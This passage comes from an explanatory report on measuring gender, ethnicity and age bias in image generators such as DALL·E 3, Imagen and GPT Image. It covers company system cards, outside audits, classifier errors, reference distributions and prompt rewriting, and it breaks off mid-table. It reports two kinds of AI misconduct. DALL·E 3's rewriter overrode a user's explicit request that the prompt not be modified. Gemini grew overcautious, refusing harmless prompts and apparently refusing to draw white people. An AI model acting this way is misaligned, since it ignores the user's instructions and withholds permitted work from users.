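| Apparent age up to 30 | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| Prompts showing only one sex | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Prompts showing only one skin-tone band | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| Prompts showing only one age group | 36.2% | 25.9% |

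Google looked beyond the overall totals because a biased model can appear balanced when the prompts include as many stereotypically feminine jobs as masculine ones. Counting the prompts that produce one-sided results avoids this problem. On that measure, Imagen 3 improved greatly for sex, although the overall share of men fell by less than five percentage points.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a single woman among many men is enough for a prompt to no longer count as one-sided. The result therefore depends heavily on how many images Google made per prompt, which it doesn't state. For a model that shows women 5% of the time, about 81% of prompts would be one-sided with four images each, 36% with 20 and under 1% with 100. Google presumably tested Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is sound. But Imagen 3's 84.5% of prompts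 with both sexes, compared with GPT-4o's 46%, doesn't show that Google's model was nearly twice as good.

A team outside the development group ran the other test to inform the model's release decision. It generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and kept its test data separate from the training data. Women made up 36% of the people whose sex was clear, compared with 30% for Imagen 2. The lightest skin tones fell from 71% to 59% of images, and the darkest rose from 0% to 0.3%.

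This test also measured age and sex together, which OpenAI's did not. In Imagen 3's images, 86% of the women appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of the men. For Imagen 2 the figures were 94% and 64%, so the gap shrank only from 30 points to 26. A model could show equal numbers of men and women in every profession and still make the women much younger, and separate entropy scores for sex and age would not detect this.

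With 100 images per profession, Google could estimate the share of women in each to within about ten percentage points. It published only the totals, which show that 36% of the people were women but not how that share varied by profession. Women could have made up 36% of both surgeons and secretaries, or 2% of surgeons and 95% of secretaries.

Google says it reviewed how its training data represented people and generated synthetic captions to make the concepts in the data more varied. Either step could have contributed to the improvement. But Google also changed the model and its later training, and it didn't report results for a version of Imagen 3 without the data work, so the results can't show how much that work mattered.

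### The choice of prompts can change the answer

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) described the people DALL·E 3 shows by default as disproportionately "White, female, and youthful". Eighteen months later, OpenAI reported that 86% of the individuals in DALL·E 3's images were men.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The earlier one drew on images that trial users had requested, and those users may often have asked for women or for scenes in which the model tends to show them. The later figure came from prompts that OpenAI wrote or chose. Between the trial and the product's release, OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT rewrites prompts. The 2023 card doesn't resolve the question, because its bias test scored the rewritten prompts rather than the images.

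An outside test supports the figure of 86%. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) asked DALL·E 3 for images of 85 occupations in spring 2024. They chose occupations that range in Finland from over 90% women to under 10%. Of the 311 usable images, 272 (87%) showed men and 39 showed women. Ideogram, a rival generator, produced 138 men and 153 women for the same occupations, so the list of jobs doesn't explain DALL·E 3's result. However, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used a different list and found that OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women for prompts such as CEO, pilot and scientist.

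GPT-4o's figure of 79% also depends on the prompts. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested GPT Image 1, the version of the model that OpenAI sells to software developers. The 75 prompts covered equal numbers of stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral professions, and 66.7% of the images showed men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports 68.5% for five occupations. OpenAI's figure may be higher simply because its prompts included fewer stereotypically female jobs, such as nursing.

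Amazon's figures show that testing with only one set of prompts can miss an imbalance between the sexes. *Amazon Titan Image Generator*, a document from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, about the model's December 2024 version, reports that women make up 52% of the faces generated for a set of retail product prompts. For 14 occupations, the difference between the sexes was under 5% in nine and larger in the other five. The largest difference was for housekeepers, 99% of whom were women.

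For a newer model, AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* reports the same 52% for retail prompts and a difference under 5% for all 14 occupations. This would be impressive, since it covers each job separately, but AWS doesn't state how many images it generated per job and names only five of the 14.

Contreras found that 48.6% of Nova Canvas's images and 48.5% of Titan's showed men, which fits Amazon's claims of overall balance. These overall figures can't confirm Amazon's claim about each occupation, because the prompts contained as many stereotypically female jobs as male ones, a design Google warned about. Titan also refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly for authority figures. If it had generated those images, its share of men might well have been higher.

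### What "12 times more likely" can mean

OpenAI's 2022 figure for DALL·E 2, mentioned earlier, is a count of users' opinions rather than of the people shown in its images, and it involved no classifier.

The firmest conclusion we can draw from the claim is that at most one user in twelve considered the old system's images diverse, since otherwise the share could not have risen twelvefold.

The twelvefold increase OpenAI reports is much weaker evidence about the new system than about the old one. OpenAI doesn't give the prompts, the number of users or the question it asked them, or explain whether each user judged one picture or several. If users judged several at once, one person from another background might have been enough for a yes. In a hypothetical test, users see four pictures at a time, each of one person, and call the set diverse if anyone in it isn't white. Raising the share of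 people who aren't white from 1% to 15% would make a yes about 12 times more likely, even though 85% of the people would still be white.

Unlike the later metrics, user opinions reflect differences that people notice. An entropy score, for example, can rise without anyone seeing a change in the images. But people differ in what they consider diverse, and even a large change in their opinions can't show which groups appeared more often or in what roles.

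### What the companies keep back

| Evaluation | Number of images | Results for separate prompts | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 per prompt; number of prompts not given | None | None named; entropy favours equal shares |
| Imagen 3, professions | 14,000 | None | None named |
| Titan | Not given | Exact shares for one of 14 occupations | None, by design |
| Nova Canvas | Not given | An upper limit for all 14 occupations | None, by design |
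| DALL·E 2 | Not given | None | World population |

The most important omission from the GPT-4o card is the number of prompts. When most prompts produce only one sex, 20 images of the same job provide little more information than one, so the precision of the overall figure depends mainly on how many different prompts OpenAI used. The choice of prompts alone could shift the male share by about nine points in either direction with 50 prompts, or about three with 500. If OpenAI used the same prompts for both models, the drop from 86% to 79% is more certain than these margins suggest, but readers can't calculate how much more.

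OpenAI also withholds the full list of prompts, the images and the identity of its classifiers, the software that assigned people to categories. It does cite public sources for the categories, the FairFace collection of labelled photographs for race and the Monk scale for skin tone. Classifiers make mistakes, and without the images nobody outside the company can check how many of the 79% were men.

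Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping prompts secret, because a developer could tune a model to a published list and raise its score more than it improves the model. Contreras withheld most of the prompts for this reason, and Google's release test relies on data that the development team doesn't use. The argument for withholding results is weaker. OpenAI could have reported the share of women for each occupation without revealing the exact wording of the prompts, and it could release the images for prompts it no longer uses. The people in those images don't exist, so releasing them would raise few privacy concerns.

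Even a private test is useful if the company repeats it and publishes the new figures. In March 2025, OpenAI called entropy and heterogeneous output frequency its key metrics for progress, but its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports neither. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) has no results comparable to those for Imagen 3.

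## How outside auditors measure bias and where they can err

OpenAI and Google have published no comparable figures for several of their later image models, so the best evidence about those models comes from outside audits. An audit usually has five steps:

1. **Choose the prompts.** The auditor writes underspecified prompts and may word each one in several ways.
2. **Generate many images.** The auditor runs each prompt dozens or hundreds of times with the same settings.
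3. **Label the people.** Annotators or software record each person's perceived sex, ethnicity or skin tone.
4. **Compare the results with a reference distribution,** such as equal shares or workforce statistics.
5. **Test for significance.** The auditor calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

Two audits from 2026 followed most of these steps but made very different choices about prompts, labels and references.

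### Four ways to ask for a person

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each model generated 400 images per prompt at its default settings, 3,200 in total. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled the sex, race and age of the people shown.

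| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, men | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, men |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The models defaulted to opposite sexes, but DeepFace labelled nearly all the people they generated as white, about 96% for Gemini and 97% for GPT.

Balestri used a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the difference in how often the two models produced women and men. If the choice of model made no difference, each would have produced about 985 women. Gemini produced 1,499 and GPT 470. The test squares each gap between the observed and expected counts, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The total is 1,395, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

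This test shows that the two models differ, but it can't show which is more biased because it doesn't compare either one with a reference distribution. The missing comparison hardly matters for Gemini, since 94% women is far from both an equal split and women's share of the world's population.

### Places, jobs and surnames

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, University of Virginia, 2026) used prompts that imply ethnicity without stating it. The idea comes from US anti-discrimination law, in which a pattern tied to neighbourhoods or surnames can count as evidence of racial discrimination. The prompts named 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames, as in "A person from Baltimore" or "A person with the last name Chen". Each prompt also specified a plain ID-style portrait, which makes faces easier to label.

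The researchers ran every prompt 100 times on Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model that can interpret images, then classified the people in the images as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The researchers compared the results for each prompt with US Census Bureau data for that place, job or surname.

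They measured the gap with total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Each p is a group's share of the images, and each q is its share in the census data. A TVD of 0 means the two distributions match, and 1 means they don't overlap. A TVD of 0.31 means 31% of the images would have to show someone from a different group to match the census.

| Average TVD | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
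|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

The overall difference between Flux and Imagen is negligible. TVD varied so much from prompt to prompt that a different set of 150 prompts could easily shift each average by two or three hundredths. Stable Diffusion's gap is much too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

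All three models showed too few Black people. Imagen was the most extreme. Gemini labelled the person as Black in only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 or so images, and Imagen fell short of the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%. The models did much better with surnames that clearly indicate a national origin, such as "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", which all had TVDs below 0.1. But surnames more common among Black Americans, such as "Charles", produced too few Black people.

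Mucher and colleagues also measured skin tone directly. Software found the skin in each picture, averaged its colour and converted the result to CIELAB, a colour system designed so that distances between colours roughly match the differences people see. Its L* value measures lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Among people labelled Black, the average L* was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen.

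Stable Diffusion had the widest variety of skin tones overall, but its ethnic mix was furthest from the census. An auditor could have ranked it best by measuring only skin tone or worst by measuring only ethnicity.

### When software misreads a face

Labelling software can make a model look more skewed than it is. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 26,400 faces from prompts that specified the person's sex. They then checked how often the labels from three programs matched the sex in the prompt. The "neutral" prompts in the table named sex and race but no trait such as happiness.

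| Correct labels | DeepFace | InsightFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral women, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.1% | 80.9% | 96.8% |
| Neutral men, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Neutral women, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 76.5% | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| Neutral men, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 100% | 89.8% | 100% |
| "Unhappy" women, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 9.7% | 12.3% | At least 88.7% |

DeepFace often misclassified women as men, especially Black women, but almost never misclassified men as women. It classified only 58.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's neutral images of Black women as female. Some of these errors may come from the generator, because Doh and colleagues treated the gender in the prompt as correct, and Stable Diffusion could have drawn a masculine face when asked for an unhappy woman. But FairFace labelled the same images far more accurately, so the generator can't account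 for most of DeepFace's errors.

DeepFace did better in a test reported in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026). On 1,832 faces from two recent generators, it classified sex correctly 92.7% of the time and race 87.7%. FairFace scored 99.7% and 95.7%.

An auditor who knows these error rates can correct for them. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give a formula for the share that a classifier will report on average. For women, it is:

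measured share = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

Here w is the true share of women, a is the proportion of women the software labels correctly, and b is the proportion of men it labels correctly. Solving for w gives:

w = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

DeepFace labelled 29.4% of the people in Balestri's GPT images as women. If its error rates on those images were the same as on neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the true figure would be about 38%, still a minority. With its error rates for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figure would be 57%, a majority. The result for "a human being" is much more reliable, because either correction leaves women at about 1%.

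The same correction doesn't work for Gemini, because dividing its measured 93.7% women by 0.765 gives an impossible 122%. DeepFace must have recognised Gemini's women more reliably than Stable Diffusion's. Auditors therefore can't apply one generator's error rate to another. They need to check a sample of their own images by hand and report the errors for each sex separately.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* used DeepFace on four versions of Stable Diffusion and included a small check of this kind, in which one author looked at 50 images and agreed with the software on 48. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The sample probably included only about 14 women, so if both mistakes were women labelled as men, DeepFace would have mislabelled about one woman in seven. Still, the error rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 portraits would have produced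 about 11 mistakes in 50, so a rate that high is unlikely across the whole study.

Errors that affect both sexes equally can make a skewed set of images look more balanced than it is. If 10% of the people shown are women and a classifier mislabels 3% of each sex, it will report 12.4% women. In one test by Teo and colleagues, even a classifier with about 97% average accuracy gave an estimate that was off by 4.98% of the true share, or about 2.5 percentage points for a true share of 50%. The improvements reported for some earlier bias-reduction methods were only 0.32% to 2.35%, smaller than this measurement error.

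### People disagree about ethnicity too

Replacing software with people doesn't solve the problem for ethnicity. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier to label people in a huge collection of web images and had two annotators check 648 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

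κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. For ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between the annotators and the classifier. If seven ethnic groups were equally common, 0.654 would mean that the two annotators chose the same label for about 70% of the images. The classifier's labels matched a person's almost as often as another person's did, so a better classifier could not remove most of the uncertainty.

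Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern categories, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, found a similar pattern with 19 raters. The raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

Wei and colleagues combined those three groups into "Others". This made their labels more reliable, but the audit could no longer detect shifts among the three groups. For example, a generator could replace every Indian face with a Middle Eastern one and get the same score.

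The University of Virginia team kept a separate Hispanic category and had two team members check 300 images. Overall, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786 and with Gemini at an average of 0.715. These scores are higher than Girrbach and colleagues', probably because the pictures were clear portraits and there were fewer categories. For the Hispanic category alone, agreement fell to 0.463.

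Gemini tended to label people as Hispanic when the human reviewers saw them as White. An error in one direction doesn't average out over thousands of images the way random disagreement does. Gemini's error could explain some of the excess of Hispanic people the audit found in Imagen's pictures for place names, and it may have made Imagen's excess of White people look smaller than it was.

High overall agreement can hide low agreement on a single category. In *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators answered 23 questions about each set of ten generated images. Their average kappa was 0.912, and the kappa between their consensus and the software was 0.822. Both figures combine all the questions, so they don't show whether any particular ethnic label is reliable.

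Human labelling also costs more, which can narrow an audit. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested whether image generators make some girls look older or more sexualised than others. The researchers found that automated methods didn't describe the pictures accurately, so they recruited 192 annotators and collected six judgments per image. Because of the cost, they did not include comparison images of Asian and Latina girls.

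### Who the labels leave out

DeepFace and FairFace label every face as male or female. Wei and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the people in generated images don't exist and have no gender identity to get wrong, so the labels only record how masculine or feminine the pictures look. This is reasonable for counting men and women. But an audit with two labels will always count zero androgynous or visibly non-binary people, even if the model shows many.

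Software that must label every person as a man or a woman can also distort the reported balance between them. If 4% of a model's images are ambiguous and the software labels them all as men, the reported share of men rises by four percentage points. When human annotators checked the classifier used by Girrbach and colleagues, it never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred a sex from clothing where the annotators had chosen "unclear". This suggests that ambiguous images are a bigger problem than confusion between men and women.

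Auditors can add a category so that annotators don't have to label every person as male or female. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators could also label a person's gender as ambiguous, and they settled disagreements through discussion.

Auditors may discard some images before labelling them. Wei and colleagues replaced pictures in which their software couldn't find a face. This happened most often with prompts for a fearful person, because several models drew people covering their faces with their hands. The replacements kept the sample size constant, but if a model draws women with covered faces more often than men, the final count will include too few women.

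### Small changes in wording and light

The largest error in an audit can come from a small change in the prompt's wording. Changing "a human being" to "someone" cut GPT Image 1.5's share of men by about 72 points, far more than DeepFace's mistakes could plausibly explain. The overall figure of 70.6% men is an average across four wordings, and it would be 85% without "someone" or 61% without "a human being".

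*Newer Is Not Fairer* used five wordings for each occupation, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". The standard deviation in the share of men across wordings was typically 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when an occupation is evenly split between men and women, so wording probably doesn't explain all of the variation.

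Lighting can also distort skin-tone measurements, because a warm lamp or a dark background changes the colour of a face in a picture. Balestri tried to correct for this by adjusting the contrast, estimating the colour of the light from the background and excluding the eyes, eyebrows and lips. Balestri's program then grouped the remaining skin pixels by colour and matched the most common colours to standard skin-tone scales.

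For the prompt "a person", the people Gemini drew averaged 5.1 on the Monk skin tone scale, where higher numbers are darker, and those GPT drew averaged 3.5. For the other three prompts, the gap was 0.6 to 1.1 shades. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted apparent skin tone by more than one shade, so only the gap for "a person" is clearly larger than the known error. Makeup may also have contributed to the gaps, because the models often gave women blush and Gemini drew mostly women.

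In the audit, DeepFace labelled 38 of the people in GPT's images as Black, but only about four of the model's 1,600 images fell into the three darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Some Black people have light skin, but a mismatch this large suggests that the race labels, the colour measurements or both were wrong for many of these pictures.

### One result, two verdicts

An audit that labels every image correctly can still find bias or no bias, depending on which reference distribution it uses. Suppose a model generates 100 images of chief executives and 30 show women. That is close to women's share of US chief executives in 2023, which was about 31% according to the official workforce data in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, but well below an equal split.

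| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too few | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| US workforce, 2023 | 31% | 1 point too few | About 91% |
| US workforce, 2015 | 27.9% | 2 points too many | About 66% |

The model is clearly biased if measured against equal shares of women and men, but it almost exactly matches the 2023 workforce. If the auditor used the older figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women* (2016), the model would show slightly too many women. Raising its share of women to 50% would fix the bias measured against equal shares but create a 19-point gap with the workforce.

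The reference population can also change which model looks best. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo did worst against the US census partly because it showed so many Asian people. Mucher and colleagues point out that its mix of people is closer to the world's population, so a global reference might have improved its rank.

### The case for each reference

Equal shares are the simplest standard. They need no statistics, so an auditor can apply them to prompts such as "someone", for which no workforce data exist. They also suit people who worry that images influence what people believe. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about the makeup of real groups. If pictures of executives affect who seems suited to the job, that is a good argument against repeating today's imbalance.

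Equal shares make much less sense when the prompt contains information about ethnicity. Few people would expect a model to show equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people for "a person with the last name Kim".

Workforce and census figures are better benchmarks for such prompts, and comparing a model's images with them can show that the model doesn't even match society as it is. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which generated images came within five percentage points of US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations.

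An image model can match the makeup of the workforce and still rarely show a group. Mucher and colleagues describe a child who asks for "a lawyer" six times and gets a white man every time. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, so a model that matched this figure would show no Black lawyer in six tries about 74% of the time.

Workforce figures can be hard to match to a prompt. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 46% women as its reference for "cleaner", which is a weighted average of the figures for janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A model that drew 60% women would show too many or too few, depending on which of these jobs the auditor used as the reference.

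World population is the best benchmark for prompts that name no place or job. It also gives auditors a standard for age, since expecting equal shares for each age group would be arbitrary. Wei and colleagues compared faces from eight models with global census data and found that in six of the models, over 80% of the faces were of people aged 20 to 39. Young Black women appeared about a quarter as often as they would in images from an unbiased generator.

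Mucher and colleagues use census data without claiming that models should match it. One reason they give is that a US public institution could be unconstitutionally compelling speech if it required AI companies to meet demographic targets. They would rather give schools and other buyers the measurements and let them decide what is fair.

A buyer would still need to decide how large a gap to accept. Smith and colleagues found that many audits name a target but set no limit for passing or failing. Significance tests can't supply one, because their results also depend on the number of images. With 10,000 images instead of 100, the gap between 30% and 31% would become statistically significant, although few people would care about it.

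If the buyer accepted a gap of up to five percentage points from the 2023 workforce figure, the model would pass with any share of women between 26% and 36%. A result of 30% from 10,000 images would show that the model had passed. If the same result came from only 100 images, the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%, so the auditor couldn't yet say whether the model had passed.

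## Rewriting the user's prompt to diversify the images

The fastest way for a developer to change who appears in its images is to edit the user's prompt instead of the model. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, a 2024 paper, describes a simple version built around Stable Diffusion XL. When a user asks for a person without giving a race or sex, GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, adds whichever is missing at random, so "a doctor" might become "an Asian female doctor". If GPT-4 chooses each sex equally often and the image model follows the edited prompt, about half of the doctors will be women, even if the model would otherwise draw only men.

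### An unfinished sentence

OpenAI introduced a fix of this kind for DALL·E 2 on July 18, 2022, according to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022). In the announcement that contained its "12 times" figure, OpenAI said only that it applied the technique "at the system level" to underspecified prompts such as "firefighter".

Users worked out how their prompts were being changed by entering unfinished sentences. Offert and Phan report that on the same day, Andy Baio entered "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". If hidden software adds "woman" to the end of that prompt, the model receives "a sign that spells woman" and puts the word on the sign. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign said "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2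 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022).

These pictures were good evidence that something was adding words to prompts, because image models of the time rarely produced readable text that wasn't in the prompt. They couldn't show how often words were added or how the software chose them. An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts "with weights based on the world's population".

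The weights controlled only the words in the prompt, and the images didn't always match those words. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that when a prompt asked for a man or woman in a particular job, 5% of DALL·E 2's images showed the opposite sex. Prompts for a "black mail carrier" and a "black crane operator" produced white people. A rewriter can therefore choose words in the right proportions without producing images in those proportions.

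Offert and Phan complain that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder called the change a "band-aid" in The Daily Beast, but acknowledged that the results were less biased than before. Rewriting the prompt immediately helps someone who wants varied pictures of firefighters, but the model still associates firefighters with men.

### How ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3

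For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, ChatGPT rewrote the whole prompt, expanding short requests into detailed descriptions, partly to make the pictures more interesting. When images from an early trial showed mostly young white women, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe more diverse people.

OpenAI tested six arrangements, some of which used a second language model to rewrite the prompt again. The scores measure how well the rewritten prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines, and are meaningful only relative to one another.

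| Second rewriter | Score with ChatGPT's original instructions | Score with its tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the setup that scored 64.0, which achieved only about a fifth of the available improvement. It gave speed, performance and user experience as its reasons. A second rewriter would have achieved much more of the improvement, but every user would have had to wait for it. Because OpenAI had changed only the instructions, it could revise or withdraw them later without retraining the image model.

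OpenAI also published some of the unintended changes that rewriting prompts caused. A picture of tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman, whom nobody had requested. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the park as well as the man. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, while describing him as African had no such effect.

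### From no women to mostly women

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* shows that DALL·E 3's results could differ strongly from its competitors'. Zoya Hammad and Nii Longdon Sowah tested 30 prompts, mostly names of professions, on four models, including DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu and Stability AI's Stable Cascade. They generated 50 images per prompt with each model and sorted the people in them by hand.

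| Share of women | DALL·E 3 | Emu | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 78% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Doctor | 82% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Surgeon | 82% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Scientist | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |

The 78% for CEOs comes from only 50 images, so it could be off by more than ten points, but it is clearly above half. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. For those prompts, the share of women exceeded both half and women's share of the world's population, which OpenAI had set as the standard for DALL·E 2.

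The researchers used OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, and it returned the rewritten prompts. The system had expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added that their prompt was complete and asked the system not to modify it, it described a Middle Eastern man in his forties instead. A user who deliberately left the doctor's sex open may not mind, but here the system overrode an explicit instruction.

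Hammad and Sowah couldn't run DALL·E 3 on the original prompts, so their results don't show what the image model would have drawn without the rewriting. They cite an earlier study in which only 29.7% of the medical students and pharmacists DALL·E 3 drew were women, and suggest that OpenAI may have changed its system between the two studies. That could also help explain why OpenAI later reported 86% men for DALL·E 3, although the prompts differed too. Two audits of DALL·E 3 can test the same image model but get different results because OpenAI changed the instructions for rewriting prompts.

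### A CEO next to an assistant

A fix that works for images of one person can fail for images of two. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for images of one person and then of pairs, with one person in a stereotypically male job and the other in a stereotypically female one. Their stereotype score is the percentage of people in the images who match the stereotype minus the percentage who don't.

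For stereotypically male jobs, the score was −30 when people appeared alone, or about 35% men. In pairs, it rose to about 50, or 75% men. The share of women in stereotypically female jobs stayed at about three-quarters.

These results suggest that the image model keeps its stereotyped associations even when its portraits are more varied. They don't prove it, because Wan and Chang didn't separate the image model's effect from the rewriter's. ChatGPT's language model has also learned stereotypes, so a rewriter could turn "a CEO and an assistant" into a male CEO and a female assistant.

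Wan and Chang also found that simple fairness instructions could overshoot and create the opposite stereotype. They got better results from a language model that looked at the finished images, judged whether they were fair and gave feedback for the next attempt. This cut the overall score for jobs from 47 to 2. The approach still leaves the image model unchanged, but unlike a rewriter that sees only text, it checks the images.

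### When the rewriter adds the stereotype

Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate 2,060 images of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, such as jogging and working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the images, including some where it was impractical for the activity.

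For DALL·E 3, Alsudais could also read the rewritten prompts. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the prompts that produced images with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others. The rewriter probably caused some of the stereotyped clothing, but its use of that word can't explain all of it, since about half of the prompts that produced such images didn't contain the word.

A language model that interprets prompts can make images more skewed even when nobody has asked it to diversify them. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared eight image generators whose weights are public. The four that use a language model to interpret prompts produced more skewed images than the four that don't. The two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't establish the cause. But when the researchers removed the system prompt, which contains the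 developer's standing instructions to the language model, the text representations of neutral job titles became less strongly associated with a particular sex.

Park and colleagues then replaced the fixed instructions with new ones for each request. The language model first identified stereotypes that the prompt might trigger, then wrote instructions to vary only what the user had left open. For "a female data engineer", it could vary age and ethnicity but not gender. This reduced skew in Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, the two models with detailed results, and hardly changed their scores on a general test of how well images match prompts. It increased computing time by 5% for one and 23% for the other. Rewriting can therefore respect the user's wording without adding much computing time, at least in systems where the developer controls the instructions.

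### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people with the image model Imagen 2. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

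About three weeks after the launch, historically false images from Gemini spread online. They included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the chatbot appeared to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Google paused the generation of all images of people on February 22 and published Raghavan's explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

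Raghavan said that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which produced the false historical images. He said the model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and promised extensive testing before Google turned the feature back on.

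Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised better launch procedures and more thorough testing.

Raghavan's explanation leaves open whether prompt rewriting caused this episode, as many people believe. "Tuning" could mean hidden instructions, further training or both. Raghavan did distinguish the Gemini app from Google's underlying models, which makes a change at the product level more likely. Whatever the mechanism, the mistake was to apply a rule for vague prompts to prompts whose historical setting already limited who should appear. Unlike "a soldier", "a German soldier in 1943" implies a likely ethnicity without naming one.

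### Measuring overcorrection

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether added diversity instructions alone can cause such errors. They used Wikipedia to establish which races or sexes were present in 756 groups of participants in historical events. They then generated images of each group with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, with and without phrases such as "from diverse racial groups" in the prompt, and used FairFace to label the faces.

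One of their measures is the share of seven racial categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. An obviously false picture can score fairly well on it. For example, a picture showing the American founding fathers as a mix of white, Black and East Asian men would be right on five of the seven categories and score 71%.

| Accuracy on racial groups present | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
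|---|---|---|
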